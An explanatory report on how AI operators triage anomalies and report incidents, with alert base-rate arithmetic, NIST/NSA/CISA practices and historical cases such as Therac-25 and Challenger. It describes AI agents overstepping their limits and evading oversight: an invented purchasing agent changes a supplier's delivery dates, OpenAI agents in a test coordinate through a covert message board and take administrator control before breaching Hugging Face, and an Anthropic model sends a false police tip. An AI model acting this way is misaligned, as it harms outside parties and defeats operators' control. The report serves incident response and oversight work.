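# Reporting AI Anomalies and Incidents: How Operators Decide What to Tell Regulators, the Public and Their Boards

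## What anomalies, near misses and incidents are, and who may need to be told

AI incident reporting is the practice of telling others when an artificial intelligence system has caused harm, nearly caused harm, or behaved in a way that the company running it did not intend. Other industries have long reported incidents. Wei and Heim (2025) review nine such industries, including nuclear power, aviation, rail and healthcare, in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. The practice is newer in AI. Perset and Aranda (2024) still called "AI incident" an emerging term in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies.

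*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that the tests companies run before releasing a model look for failures someone has anticipated, and that real use brings others. When something odd happens, someone has to decide whether it matters and who should be told, and at first that person usually works for the company concerned.

### The terms, and an example

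An operator is a company that develops or runs an AI system and holds the records of what the system did. If one company builds a model and another runs it, both are operators and each holds part of the record. Some operators are also frontier developers, a legal category for companies that train models using more than a set amount of computing (10^26 operations in the US state laws).

An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line. Companies use the word loosely in their marketing. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), the rulebook for a public collection of AI harms and near harms, therefore tells editors to look at what the system did, such as deleting files or sending messages through permissions someone had given it.

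An invented case can illustrate the remaining terms. An operator uses an unreleased model as an agent in its own purchasing office, where it compares suppliers' prices and recommends orders. An employee reads the logs, the running record of the agent's actions, and finds that the agent has also drafted a message asking a supplier to postpone another customer's delivery. Nobody asked for the message, and the agent did not send it. This is an anomaly, meaning behaviour that the operator did not intend or expect and has not yet explained. The explanation may be harmless, for example that the agent copied a phrase from an old email.

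Ten days later the agent sends a message of the same kind. A clerk at the supplier finds it odd, rings the customer to check, and throws the message away. That is a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not.

The following week the agent enters the supplier's scheduling system without permission and changes a delivery date. A dispatcher notices that evening and changes the date back. Nobody has been harmed so far, but this is already an incident, meaning an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted without authorisation on someone else's systems. Then the agent makes a second change, which the dispatcher misses. As a result, a clinic's refrigerated medicine arrives three days late and two patients fall ill.

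Legislators have defined narrower categories of events that companies must report, called "serious incidents" in the European Union and "critical safety incidents" in California, New York and Illinois.

### What the OECD and the AI Incident Database count

Perset and Aranda define an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly causes actual harm. They list four kinds of harm: harm to people's health, including mental health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights or of certain legally protected rights; and harm to property, communities or the environment, with property including an organisation's financial and reputational losses. If an event could plausibly have led to such harm but did not, they call it an AI hazard, a category that includes near misses. They use separate terms for more severe events,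 up to the "AI disaster", which disrupts a whole community or society.

The editors of the AI Incident Database use a lower threshold. They define an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played an important part. Editors ask whether the event would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) explains that the definition still requires an event. Submissions about risks that had not yet become events piled up in the review queue, and the database now files these separately as "issues".

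Applied to the purchasing agent, the two definitions give different records. The last column shows what remains when someone counts only harm that happened.

| What the agent did | Term | OECD | AI Incident Database | Realised harm only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafted a message and did not send it | Anomaly | Hazard, if harm was plausible | No incident | 0 |
| Sent a message, which a clerk threw away | Near miss | Hazard | Incident (near harm) | 0 |
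| Changed a date, which a dispatcher restored | Incident | Hazard, unless the repair cost counts as harm | Incident (near harm) | 0, with the same proviso |
| Changed a date, after which patients fell ill | Incident | Incident | Incident | 1 |

A count of realised harm therefore includes only the last of these four events and omits the three that might have warned the operator. Researchers sometimes have good reason to count this way. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 incidents with what companies disclose. It pools records from several databases and, for events found only in the OECD's monitor, keeps only those in which harm occurred. That filter suits a comparison with actual harms, but an operator that applied it to its internal records would discard its early evidence.

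Even under the database's broader definition, Atherton and McGregor accept a near harm only if something independent of the system prevented the outcome. Editors record a case in which a robot moves dangerously and a worker cuts the power, but usually not one in which the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down. Similarly, the purchasing agent's message gets an entry because the clerk's telephone call prevented the harm, but it probably would not if a filter built into the agent had blocked it. The rule keeps a public database from filling up with reports of safeguards that worked. But the operator learns nearly the same thing about the model in both cases, because it tried to send the message each time.

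Sources also differ in how they use the word "hazard". Wei and Heim use it for a condition of the system, such as the agent's readiness to interfere with other customers' deliveries. The hazard becomes a "situation" once the system comes into contact with the outside world, here when the agent gets access to email. Events come after that, and Wei and Heim divide them into near misses and harm events, calling both incidents. They would therefore class the clerk's discarded message as an incident, while the OECD would class it as a hazard.

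No definition settles how many incidents the example contains, and Sidhu and colleagues list this question among the field's open problems. An editor could treat the whole affair as one traceable episode or give the late medicine its own record. The choice affects how serious the events look from inside the company. Perset and Aranda included a "series of events" in their definition because, they note, smaller incidents can accumulate into a serious one. An operator that files the message and the first changed date as two unrelated minor events may not notice that they belong to a series.

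### Why the operator usually knows first

On the day the medicine failed to arrive, the clinic knew that a delivery was late. The supplier could see that somebody had changed a date, and might have put it down to a typing error. Only the operator could compare the unsent draft, the message and the two changes, because all four were in its logs. It also had the model, which nobody outside had used, and the results of its earlier tests, which might show whether the model had done anything similar before.

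The same imbalance holds across the industry. Sidhu and colleagues find that regulations and standards mostly assign monitoring to the organisations that develop, provide or deploy AI systems, which use operational data that only they can access. Automatic filters screen a model's inputs and outputs as it runs, slower programs examine whatever the filters flag, and periodic log reviews check for patterns that both have missed. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of the state's governor, describes "systemic opacity in key areas" among developers and lists subjects on which outsiders lack information, including safety practices, testing before release and effects after release.

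Public databases cannot close this gap because they depend on what has already been made public. The OECD's monitor draws on a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day, and the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* says that the events it finds are probably only a subset of those that occur. The AI Incident Database records publicly documented allegations, so its broad definition of near harm helps only if somebody has published something. Nobody has published anything about the events in the example. All four rows of the table, including the patients' illness, could be missing from every public record because no one outside the operator knows that an AI system was involved.

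Even with a complete list of incidents, outsiders would not know how often things go wrong. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, explains that reported harms could double because systems fail more often, because reporting or detection has improved, or because people use the systems twice as much. Regulators can calculate crashes per million miles for self-driving cars because they know how many miles the cars have driven. For an agent, the equivalent of miles would be the number of tasks it has carried out, which is also in the operator's records.

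Outsiders sometimes notice a problem before the operator does. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Those people may include the operator's own engineers, so the figure is better evidence of the limits of automated monitoring than of outsiders noticing first. But some harms are spread so thinly that only the people who suffer them can notice them, and several companies often hold parts of the evidence. If the supplier's dispatcher had called the operator about the first changed date, the operator might have learned of the intrusion before anyone read the log.

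The operator's position also differs from that of a company that has suffered a break-in. In ordinary computer security, as *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) describes it, an attacker exploits a weakness and harms the operator. In the purchasing agent case, the operator's own system harmed the supplier and the clinic, and the operator holds the evidence, so reporting the incident means giving evidence against itself.

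### Who may need to be told, and what they can do

Inside the company, employees escalate a concern by passing it up to people with the authority to stop work or notify outsiders. Senior managers can take steps that the employee who found the draft message may not have the authority to take, such as suspending the agent, holding back a model due for release, giving investigators time and access, and approving a call to the supplier.

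The board of directors does not run the purchasing office and will rarely decide what happens to one agent. But it can ask why managers let the agent carry on after the first message, commission a review by people who do not report to those managers, and change how much risk the company accepts. Directors can take these steps before patients fall ill only if someone tells them about events that ended well.

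Notification means telling an outside body, usually in confidence. The affected organisation needs it most urgently. A supplier that learned of the first unauthorised change could search its schedule for others, lock the agent out and keep its own records as evidence. It also knows which customer was waiting for which delivery, which the operator may not. The first change did no harm, but a prompt call about it might have prevented the second.

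Wei and Heim write that a regulator can share the facts it receives with other companies or agencies, make them public, audit the operator, or take regulatory action. They warn that these uses conflict, because a company that expects a fine is less willing to volunteer information others could learn from. Bommasani and colleagues argue that reports also help officials see which risks existing powers already cover and where new powers may be needed. Government bodies other than regulators have begun to ask for reports too. Hoefer (2026) writes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that in October 2026 a White House task force said AI developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and then put an official in charge of designing a way to report them.

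Disclosure means making an event public. Customers can then reconsider what they let an agent do unsupervised, researchers can try to reproduce the behaviour, and rival operators can search their own logs for it. People the operator could not have identified, perhaps including the clinic in the example, may recognise that they were affected. An operator can correct a published account later but cannot take it back, so it has reason to check the details carefully before publishing, but this is a poor reason to leave the supplier uninformed in the meantime.

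Reports can come from people other than the operator. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) drew up a reporting form for the OECD in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*. Users, affected people, public-interest groups and officials can fill it in, as can the company that made the system. Only seven of its 29 fields are compulsory, including the type of harm and the severity. The severity scale begins at "hazard", so people can also use the form to report a near miss.

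### The order of decisions

From the first odd log entry to a finished inquiry, an operator faces roughly seven decisions.

1. Notice. An employee, an automated monitor or an outsider picks out behaviour that the operator did not intend. The operator must then make sure that the relevant logs survive.
2. Sort. In triage, the first sorting of alerts, staff decide whether to dismiss the matter, watch for a repetition or investigate.
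3. Escalate. Staff decide who above them must know, and how soon.
4. Check legal duties. Lawyers and technical staff compare the facts with each law's category of reportable event and work out when any deadline began.
5. Notify. The operator tells the affected organisations, and the authorities where the law requires it or where they could help.
6. Publish. The operator decides whether to make the event public, and in how much detail.
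7. Investigate. Investigators establish the cause, and managers decide what to change and with whom to share the findings.

In practice, these steps overlap. Staff need to investigate an event a little before they can sort it, and the full inquiry may continue for months after publication. A supplier whose schedule is wrong tonight needs a call before the lawyers have finished. Legal deadlines can also expire before anyone knows the cause, so operators will often have to report events they cannot yet explain.

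OpenAI adopted a process in September 2026 that follows much the same order. Gulf News' *OpenAI unveils system to track and disclose AI misalignment incidents* reports that any employee may flag a suspected case. Investigators then assess what happened, what remains unknown, whether the event affected anyone outside the company, and whether to publish. The draft message in the purchasing office would enter such a process only if the employee who found it thought it worth flagging.

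## Deciding whether an unexplained behaviour is noise

If the employee who found the purchasing agent's draft message flags it, someone has to decide whether to dismiss it, watch for a repeat or investigate. The message is one of many oddities, most with ordinary explanations, and that person may have only a few minutes for each.

### From a signal to a closed case

Operators receive signals from automated monitors, their own staff and outsiders. In a study of cloud services by Yan and colleagues (2025), cited by Sidhu and colleagues, people raised 38.3% of incidents. At that rate, an operator that sorted only its monitors' alerts would miss more than a third of its incidents. The share may differ for misbehaving agents, since cloud incidents can be ordinary outages. Either way, it makes sense to put a monitor's alert and a supplier's phone call in the same queue, where someone may notice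 that both concern the same agent.

Staff first check whether the event happened and whether anyone asked for it. They rule out a duplicate alert or a fault in the monitor, then compare what the agent did with what its task allowed. For the purchasing agent, this comparison would show that its task of comparing prices did not include writing to a supplier about another customer's delivery. People trained in computer security may skip this step because they look for an intruder, and an agent works through an account its operator gave it. Anthropic and Microsoft both told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, that existing federal definitions of an incident do not fit an authorised agent that causes harm, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026).

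Staff then give the case a severity level, which sets how fast people must act. A typical scale, from an Open Security Architecture template, ranks cases by business impact from P1 (critical) to P4 (informational). An unsent draft would be P4 on that scale because it had no impact. Anomalies are better scored by what the agent tried to do and what would have followed if it had succeeded. Sidhu and colleagues find no standard classification for AI incidents, so operators have to work out such scales themselves.

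Staff should save the records before anyone knows whether they matter. In May 2026, participants in a NIST workshop noted that incidents can be hard to reproduce because AI systems may give different outputs under similar conditions, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. If staff ran the purchasing agent again, it might produce a price comparison with nothing wrong in it. They need records of the agent's instructions, its actions and any recent change to its task or permissions. Sidhu and colleagues add the organisation's own records, such as who approved a design change. Collecting these records takes time when the logs are scattered across several systems, which is one of the obstacles to monitoring that NIST lists, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Report Examines Barriers to Monitoring AI Systems*.

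Operators also need to keep logs for longer than it takes them to notice a problem. An Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police on July 18, 2026, and the company did not detect it for 72 days, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an article by a security company executive. An operator that deleted its logs after 30 days would have had no logs of the incident left to examine. Keeping logs longer means storing more user data, which Sidhu and colleagues count as a privacy drawback.

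Every open case needs one named owner. Without one, the responder who handled an alert on Saturday can go off shift, and another team can mistake the same problem for a new one on Monday. The owner should be able to demand logs from other teams and should have a deadline for reporting.

The owner can close the case once a written explanation fits everything in the log and has passed a check that it would have failed if wrong. The harmless explanation for the draft message was that the agent had copied a phrase from an old email. The owner can close the case if they find that email and confirm that the agent read it before drafting. Otherwise the case stays open, however plausible the explanation sounds. "Probably a quirk of the model" never meets this condition because no observation could contradict it. If nobody can explain a case and it does not justify more work, the owner puts it on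 watch, with a review date and a note of what would reopen it. The agent's second message, ten days later, would then have been added to an existing file.

### How often an alert is real

Most alerts are false even when the monitor is good. Suppose the purchasing company now runs agents on 100,000 tasks a month, and in 20 of them an agent does something seriously unauthorised. The monitor flags 90% of those 20 tasks and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

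It therefore catches 18 of the 20. It also flags 1% of the 99,980 harmless tasks, or about 1,000. Staff receive 1,018 alerts, of which 18 are real, so the chance that any one of them is real is 1.8%, or 1 in 57. In general, if b is the share of tasks in which something is truly wrong (the base rate), d the share of those that the monitor detects, and f the share of harmless tasks that it flags, then

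chance that an alert is real = (b × d) ÷ (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

The monitor flags only 1% of harmless tasks, yet 98% of its alerts are false because nearly all tasks are harmless. Someone who opens 50 alerts has about a 40% chance of finding no real problem, and may reasonably start to expect the next one to be false too.

The company could make the monitor less sensitive. If this cuts false alarms to 100 a month and real detections to 12, about 11% of alerts are real, but the monitor misses eight serious events instead of two. Alternatively, the company could keep the monitor as it is and have a person make the quick first check described above. If that person clears 95% of the false alarms and wrongly clears one of the 18 real alerts, 17 real cases remain among about 67, or about one in four.

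That improvement depends on the person looking at something the monitor did not. If both treat anything an agent does during a test as part of the test, the person's review adds little.

### When an alert is worth investigating

Let p be the chance that an alert is real, C the cost of investigating it, and L the part of the loss that a timely investigation would prevent if the alert is real. Investigating prevents an average loss of p × L, so it is worthwhile when p × L is greater than C, or equivalently when p is greater than C ÷ L.

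In the invented company, an investigation takes one person two days and costs $2,000. When an agent intrudes on another company's systems and nobody stops it, the average loss is $2 million. Investigating an alert is therefore worthwhile if the chance that it is real exceeds a threshold of 1 in 1,000, and a 1.8% chance is nearly 18 times that. Investigating all 1,018 alerts would cost about $2 million and prevent losses of $36 million, although some 1,000 of the investigations would find nothing. If the monitor were instead looking for agents that leave untidy files behind, at a loss of $10,000 each, the threshold would be 20%, and staff could count the alerts without investigating them.

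A high rate of false alarms is therefore a poor reason to stop investigating when the possible loss is large. But the 1,018 investigations would take 2,036 working days a month, or around 100 full-time investigators. A company with five has to rank its alerts by p × L and investigate the highest first. It also has to weigh each investigation against the ones it displaces.

The rule is less useful when nobody knows p, as is usual with a new model. Published base rates vary widely. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*, which summarises an article sponsored by a security company, reports that one unnamed laboratory disclosed six incidents in 141,006 evaluations. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found unauthorised real-world activity in 10 of 122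 runs. Each rate would imply the following for the invented company, with the same monitor and the same $2 million loss.

| Base rate | Runs with a serious event | Chance that an alert is real | Expected loss per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory in Lebanon24 | 6 in 141,006 | 0.4% | $7,600 |
| Invented example | 20 in 100,000 | 1.8% | $35,000 |
| UK institute in Eurasia Review | 10 in 122 | 89% | $1.8 million |

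The two published rates differ by a factor of about 1,900, and they do not measure quite the same thing. The UK institute allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards to find the limit of what the models could do, while the laboratory could count only the incidents it found. With a loss of $2 million, all three rows pass the threshold, so the choice of row does not matter. With a loss of $100,000, the threshold rises to 2% and only the last row passes, so the decision would depend on a number the company does not have.

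When staff don't know p, they can use the rule to work out how low p would have to be to justify dismissing the alert, then ask what evidence they have that it is that low. For an intrusion alert, the chance that it is real would have to be below 1 in 1,000, and staff often have no evidence for that. An operator can also list in advance the behaviours that staff must always investigate, regardless of the estimated odds.

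Judging alerts one at a time can also hide real trouble. Suppose the company gets a second signal about the same agent, and then a third, each ten times as common when something is really wrong. If the signals are independent, the chance that the trouble is real rises from 1.8% to 15% and then to 64%. But if three teams each know about only one signal, each will still put the chance at 1.8%.

L is also easy to underestimate because much of the loss may fall on someone else. Staff have to decide separately whether to stop the agent while they investigate. Pausing it is worthwhile when the loss expected during the investigation exceeds the harm done by pausing, which for an internal test may be only a delay.

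### What OpenAI knew before its agents breached Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Many of the agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures how well a model can find and exploit software weaknesses. In August OpenAI published its *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which shows that staff had seen parts of the problem three times before the breach. The report describes their decisions more fully than their reasons, some of which readers have to infer.

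Around May 26, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board. Agents in training had been leaving notes for one another in an internal service that supplied them with software packages. The team also saw agents reach the internet without permission. OpenAI does not say how the team explained this or whom it told. The natural harmless explanation would have been an oddity confined to a few training runs. The team could have tested that by searching other runs for replies to the notes, which would have shown that the behaviour was not isolated. Agents had been finding and adding notes since May 13.

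On June 27, a security monitor flagged unusual scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the message board and moving through the network. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run "was not required". They seem to have accepted that the activity belonged to a cybersecurity test, in which agents are supposed to attack things. It did come from the test, but that didn't establish that the test allowed it. Staff could have compared the systems the agents were touching with their assigned targets, which did not include the package service. They could also have checked the accounts on that service, where agents had created administrator accounts the day before.

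Late on July 4 the package service stopped working under the volume of agent activity. Responders opened a security incident on July 5 and found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the service. The responders took it offline, saved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. On July 6 OpenAI told JFrog, which makes the software, about the flaw the agents had used. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on July 7.

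This was a sensible response to a software flaw. The flaw explained how the agents had gained control, but not why they had kept trying for weeks or why they were helping one another. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know on July 6 that the message board existed, or that the communication between agents was significant. The responders had identified the board on June 27, and the internal team had seen it in May.

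If the flaw had been the whole problem, the agents would have stayed within bounds once OpenAI fixed it. Staff could have tested this by reading the messages in the saved storage, then closely monitoring a few tasks in the rebuilt service. They already had a hint, since OpenAI's timeline lists three failed attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service on July 6, the day before the evaluations resumed. Agents were back on the internet on July 8 and set up a new message board the same day.

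Between July 11 and July 13, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI did not find out until a week later (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had broken in. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. It assumed that someone else was responsible and that it might be a victim. It could have tested that assumption by searching its own agents' records for activity involving Hugging Face.

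On July 19 a monitor flagged unusual account activity, and responders linked it to ExploitGym. They began stopping the runs about five and a half hours after the alert, when they still had no reason to connect the activity to Hugging Face. On July 20 they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials in its response to the attack, and that the name of an OpenAI server appeared in its evidence. The two companies compared their findings and established the connection within the day. OpenAI made it public on July 21.

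### OpenAI's verdict and the changes it announced

OpenAI concluded in hindsight that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* says more bluntly that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. The headline of The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* goes further than OpenAI did, since an earlier response might not have prevented the breach. The article also expresses doubt that European reporting rules covered the main model involved, which OpenAI had never released.

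The blunter reading fits June 27 best. By then responders had confirmed that agents were moving through the network, so nobody needed to work out whether the alert was false. OpenAI only had to decide whether to pause the run. When it did interrupt its evaluations in July, the interruption lasted about two days, a minor disruption compared with a break-in at another company. The May observation is harder to judge, because OpenAI does not say how many other oddities its staff were looking at, and a warning stands out more once the outcome is known, as older cases in other industries also show. Little independent evidence exists on either decision, since the outside inquiry that OpenAI commissioned covered only July 7 to 13.

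OpenAI now aims for its monitors to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of flagging concerning activity, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged cannot conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company is also building a way to stop evaluations automatically when nobody responds.

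This rule deals with the unknown p by making a pause the default, but its effect depends on what counts as a false positive. If the term covers only mistakes by the monitor, the rule would have stopped the run on June 27. If staff may also apply it to real activity that they think belongs to the test, the same people could have reached the same decision within the half hour.

OpenAI is also writing a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, with a response for each level of severity. The list includes attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents, both of which staff saw in May and June. The company says it will specify which teams must take part in a response, and who may decide to pause activity, isolate systems or approve a restart. These changes address a problem from July 6, when the people approving the response lacked information that their colleagues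 had.

OpenAI also says that its current monitors, which read a model's written reasoning as well as its actions, would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. It made that estimate after learning what to look for. The extra notice would have helped only if staff had acted on it, and the alert of June 27, two weeks before the breach, did not prevent it.

### What NIST, the NSA and CISA ask for

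On October 16, 2026, NIST published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced agents. NIST wrote them with the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks. The agencies use the Trump administration's term for AI, "super intelligence" or SI.

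They define an "SI control incident" as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator set on the task or on human oversight. A "near-miss" is an event that did not become an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Hoefer notes that a control incident counts even if it affects no one outside the developer. Under these definitions, the events OpenAI's staff saw in May and on June 27 would probably have qualified as at least near-misses, well before any agent reached Hugging Face.

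The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises the practices. Before a run, operators should define what each agent may do and where, so that triage staff can compare its behaviour with those limits. They should score incidents by severity and provide a channel for outside reports. They should monitor the model, the software around it, the machine it runs on and the network, and keep agents away from the monitors and logs. They should also plant decoys, called "canaries", that reveal when an agent has gone where it should not. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that operators need a shutdown policy that covers monitor outages and tampering as well as unintended activity.

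After an incident, the agencies want operators to preserve the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), its environment and its logs, as far as investigators need them, including records of actions that safeguards rejected. Like the failed connections of July 6, a blocked attempt may show that an agent is still trying, even if the attempt did no harm. People should verify the key facts, and models from a different family than the one under investigation should cross-check them. The operator should automatically shut down the affected runs, pause similar agents and find out whether they were also involved.

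The conditions for restarting are the strictest. The operator should confirm that its monitors, logs, permission limits and shutdown mechanisms work, and that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the agent's actions. Someone must also document the decision and the remaining risk. OpenAI restarted its evaluations two days after discovering that agents had taken over an internal service. A replay would have tested the repairs but might not have revealed that agents would find another route, so pausing and checking similar agents might have mattered more.

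The agencies' definition excludes actions caused by an attacker, such as those that follow from a malicious instruction hidden in a web page the agent reads, but this exclusion is hard to apply during triage. According to the article that Lebanon24 summarises, investigators often cannot tell what an agent was trying to do when an incident occurs. At that point they have an account, its permissions and a log. Waiting to establish the cause before choosing a category would lose time, so staff have to treat the event as a possible control incident until they can rule that out.

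TechRadar also objects that the list of things to monitor omits the accounts and access tokens through which a deployed agent acts. Records of their use can show what an agent did even when its own log is missing or wrong. The author's company sells security services, but the point matters for operators like the purchasing company, whose agent works through other firms' systems. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents and say only that they may also apply to those that deploy them. NIST also plans to revise its general incident-response guide and, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, is considering a separate part on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions.

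## Past warnings that were explained away

The responders at OpenAI who let a test run continue in June 2026 attributed the activity they saw to a security exercise. People in other industries have accepted similar explanations for months or years, and investigators have since worked out who knew what and when. Four of the cases below concern a radiation machine, a nuclear reactor, a space shuttle and a satellite, and two concern chatbots.

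### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with beams of electrons or X-rays. Its maker, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), installed eleven of them in the United States and Canada. Six patients are known to have received massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructed the events from lawsuits and regulators' files.

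On June 3, 1985, a patient in Marietta, Georgia, felt intense heat during treatment and told the technician, "You burned me." The technician replied that this was impossible. The hospital's physicist, Tim Still, asked AECL whether the machine could fire its electron beam without spreading it out, which would concentrate the dose. AECL's engineers called back three days later and said it could not. AECL's quality assurance manager recalled that Still had asked "some rather odd questions". The physicist later estimated that the patient had received at least 15,000 rads, compared with about 200 in a typical treatment.

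Seven weeks later the machine in Hamilton, Ontario, burned a second patient. AECL could not reproduce the fault but suspected one of the small switches that signaled the turntable's position to the computer. It changed the switch system and told hospitals that the hazard had fallen by "at least five orders of magnitude", or a factor of at least 100,000. Its warning letter to American users did not mention that anyone had been hurt.

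In December 1985 a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed a striped burn on her hip. The staff ruled out chemotherapy, then X-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes, but they did not. AECL wrote to the hospital that no malfunction could have caused the damage and that there had apparently been no similar cases. The staff settled on "cause unknown". The hospital's physicist later explained that, after the claimed improvement in safety, they did not believe the machine could be at fault.

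In March 1986 a machine in Tyler, Texas, stopped during a treatment and displayed "Malfunction 54". It showed a dose far too low, because the actual dose was so high that it had overwhelmed the sensors. The operator pressed the key to proceed, as she usually did when the machine paused. (Staff at another clinic saw as many as 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days.) AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day, said it could not overdose a patient, and suggested an electrical fault. An outside firm found none, and the hospital put the machine back into service. Four days later it gave another patient an overdose, with the same operator and the same message, and both patients died.

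The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then investigated with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed. They found that the fault appeared when someone corrected a prescription very quickly, as an experienced operator would. AECL could not reproduce it until Hager explained how fast to type. Its engineers then measured a dose of 25,000 rads, ten months after Still's telephone call.

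Even this explanation was incomplete. In January 1987 a different software error caused another overdose in Yakima. The burn had the same stripes as the one the staff had failed to explain a year earlier. Leveson and Turner criticise AECL for deciding on a cause without enough evidence and for assuming that correcting one error would prevent further accidents.

### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

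On September 24, 1977, a relief valve at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio opened to release pressure and stuck open, letting cooling water escape. Emergency pumps started automatically, but the operators cut them back because a gauge showed that the pressuriser, a tank connected to the cooling system, was filling up. They had been trained to avoid that. The gauge was misleading because water was boiling in the reactor and the steam was pushing water up into the tank while the system as a whole was losing it. After about 20 minutes the operators noticed the open valve and blocked the line. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power and suffered no serious damage.

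Joe Kelly, an engineer at the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, suggested in a November 1 memo that the company warn its other customers. Devanney's blog post *A Little Background*, which is scathing about the company, reports that a colleague in the department responsible for operator training replied that the operators had done the right thing, since everything had turned out well. Bert Dunn, who was in charge of emergency cooling, sent a stronger memo in February 1978, warning that the same events at full power could damage the fuel.

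The list of exhibits from a hearing of the Kemeny Commission (1979), the presidential inquiry into Three Mile Island, confirms the paper trail but not the tone or office rivalry that Devanney describes. It includes the reply to Kelly, two memos from Dunn, and a later memo from the training side to yet another manager. That last memo asked whether Dunn's advice might cause a different problem by overfilling the cooling system. The question was reasonable, but nobody had answered it by the following spring.

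On March 28, 1979, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a reactor from the same manufacturer was running near full power. The operators cut back the pumps for the same reason. More than two hours passed before anyone blocked the line, and about half the core melted. In Atomic Insights' *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, a former Davis-Besse operator recalls not believing that the staff at Three Mile Island didn't know what had happened at his plant eighteen months earlier. Babcock & Wilcox sent its customers new instructions only after the accident.

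### Challenger and the normalisation of deviance

The space shuttle's booster rockets came in segments, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints between them. The designers did not expect hot gas to touch the rings. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the problem with the joints to 1977, when a test showed that they opened under pressure instead of closing. Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre, which managed the boosters, objected to the design. In 1979 they called the defence of it by Thiokol, the manufacturer, "completely unacceptable", but Thiokol disagreed.

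In November 1981 a space shuttle returned from the programme's second flight with 0.053 inches burned out of one of the O-rings that sealed its booster joints. NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center did not enter the damage in its tracking system, and managers did not report it at the top-level review before the next flight. After further damage in 1984, Thiokol, which made the boosters, blamed holes in the putty that protected the rings. It calculated that gas could burn away at most 0.090 inches, and in a laboratory test a ring with 0.095 inches missing still sealed. NASA accepted the erosion because of that 5% margin.

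In April 1985 a ring in one of the nozzle joints lost 0.171 inches of material, nearly twice the supposed maximum. Marshall's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, placed a formal constraint on launches and then waived it for every flight that followed. Engineers concluded that the pressure in the pre-launch leak test had been too low to reveal a bad seal, so they raised it. Both organisations knew that a higher pressure blew more holes in the putty. After the change, 88% of flights came back with damage in a nozzle joint.

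The warnings also became shorter as they went up. An 18-page analysis for a 1985 review included a warning that cold weather made leaks more likely. By the time it reached the top level, it was a single page that did not mention temperature. In December a Thiokol engineer proposed closing the O-ring problem in the tracking system, although work on a solution continued. When the commission asked him why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." The system listed the problem as closed on January 23, 1986.

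Challenger was due to launch five days later in unusually cold weather. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall centre, Thiokol's engineers warned the night before the launch that the cold could stop the rings from working, but company executives and Marshall managers rejected a delay. A joint failed soon after ignition, and all seven crew members died.

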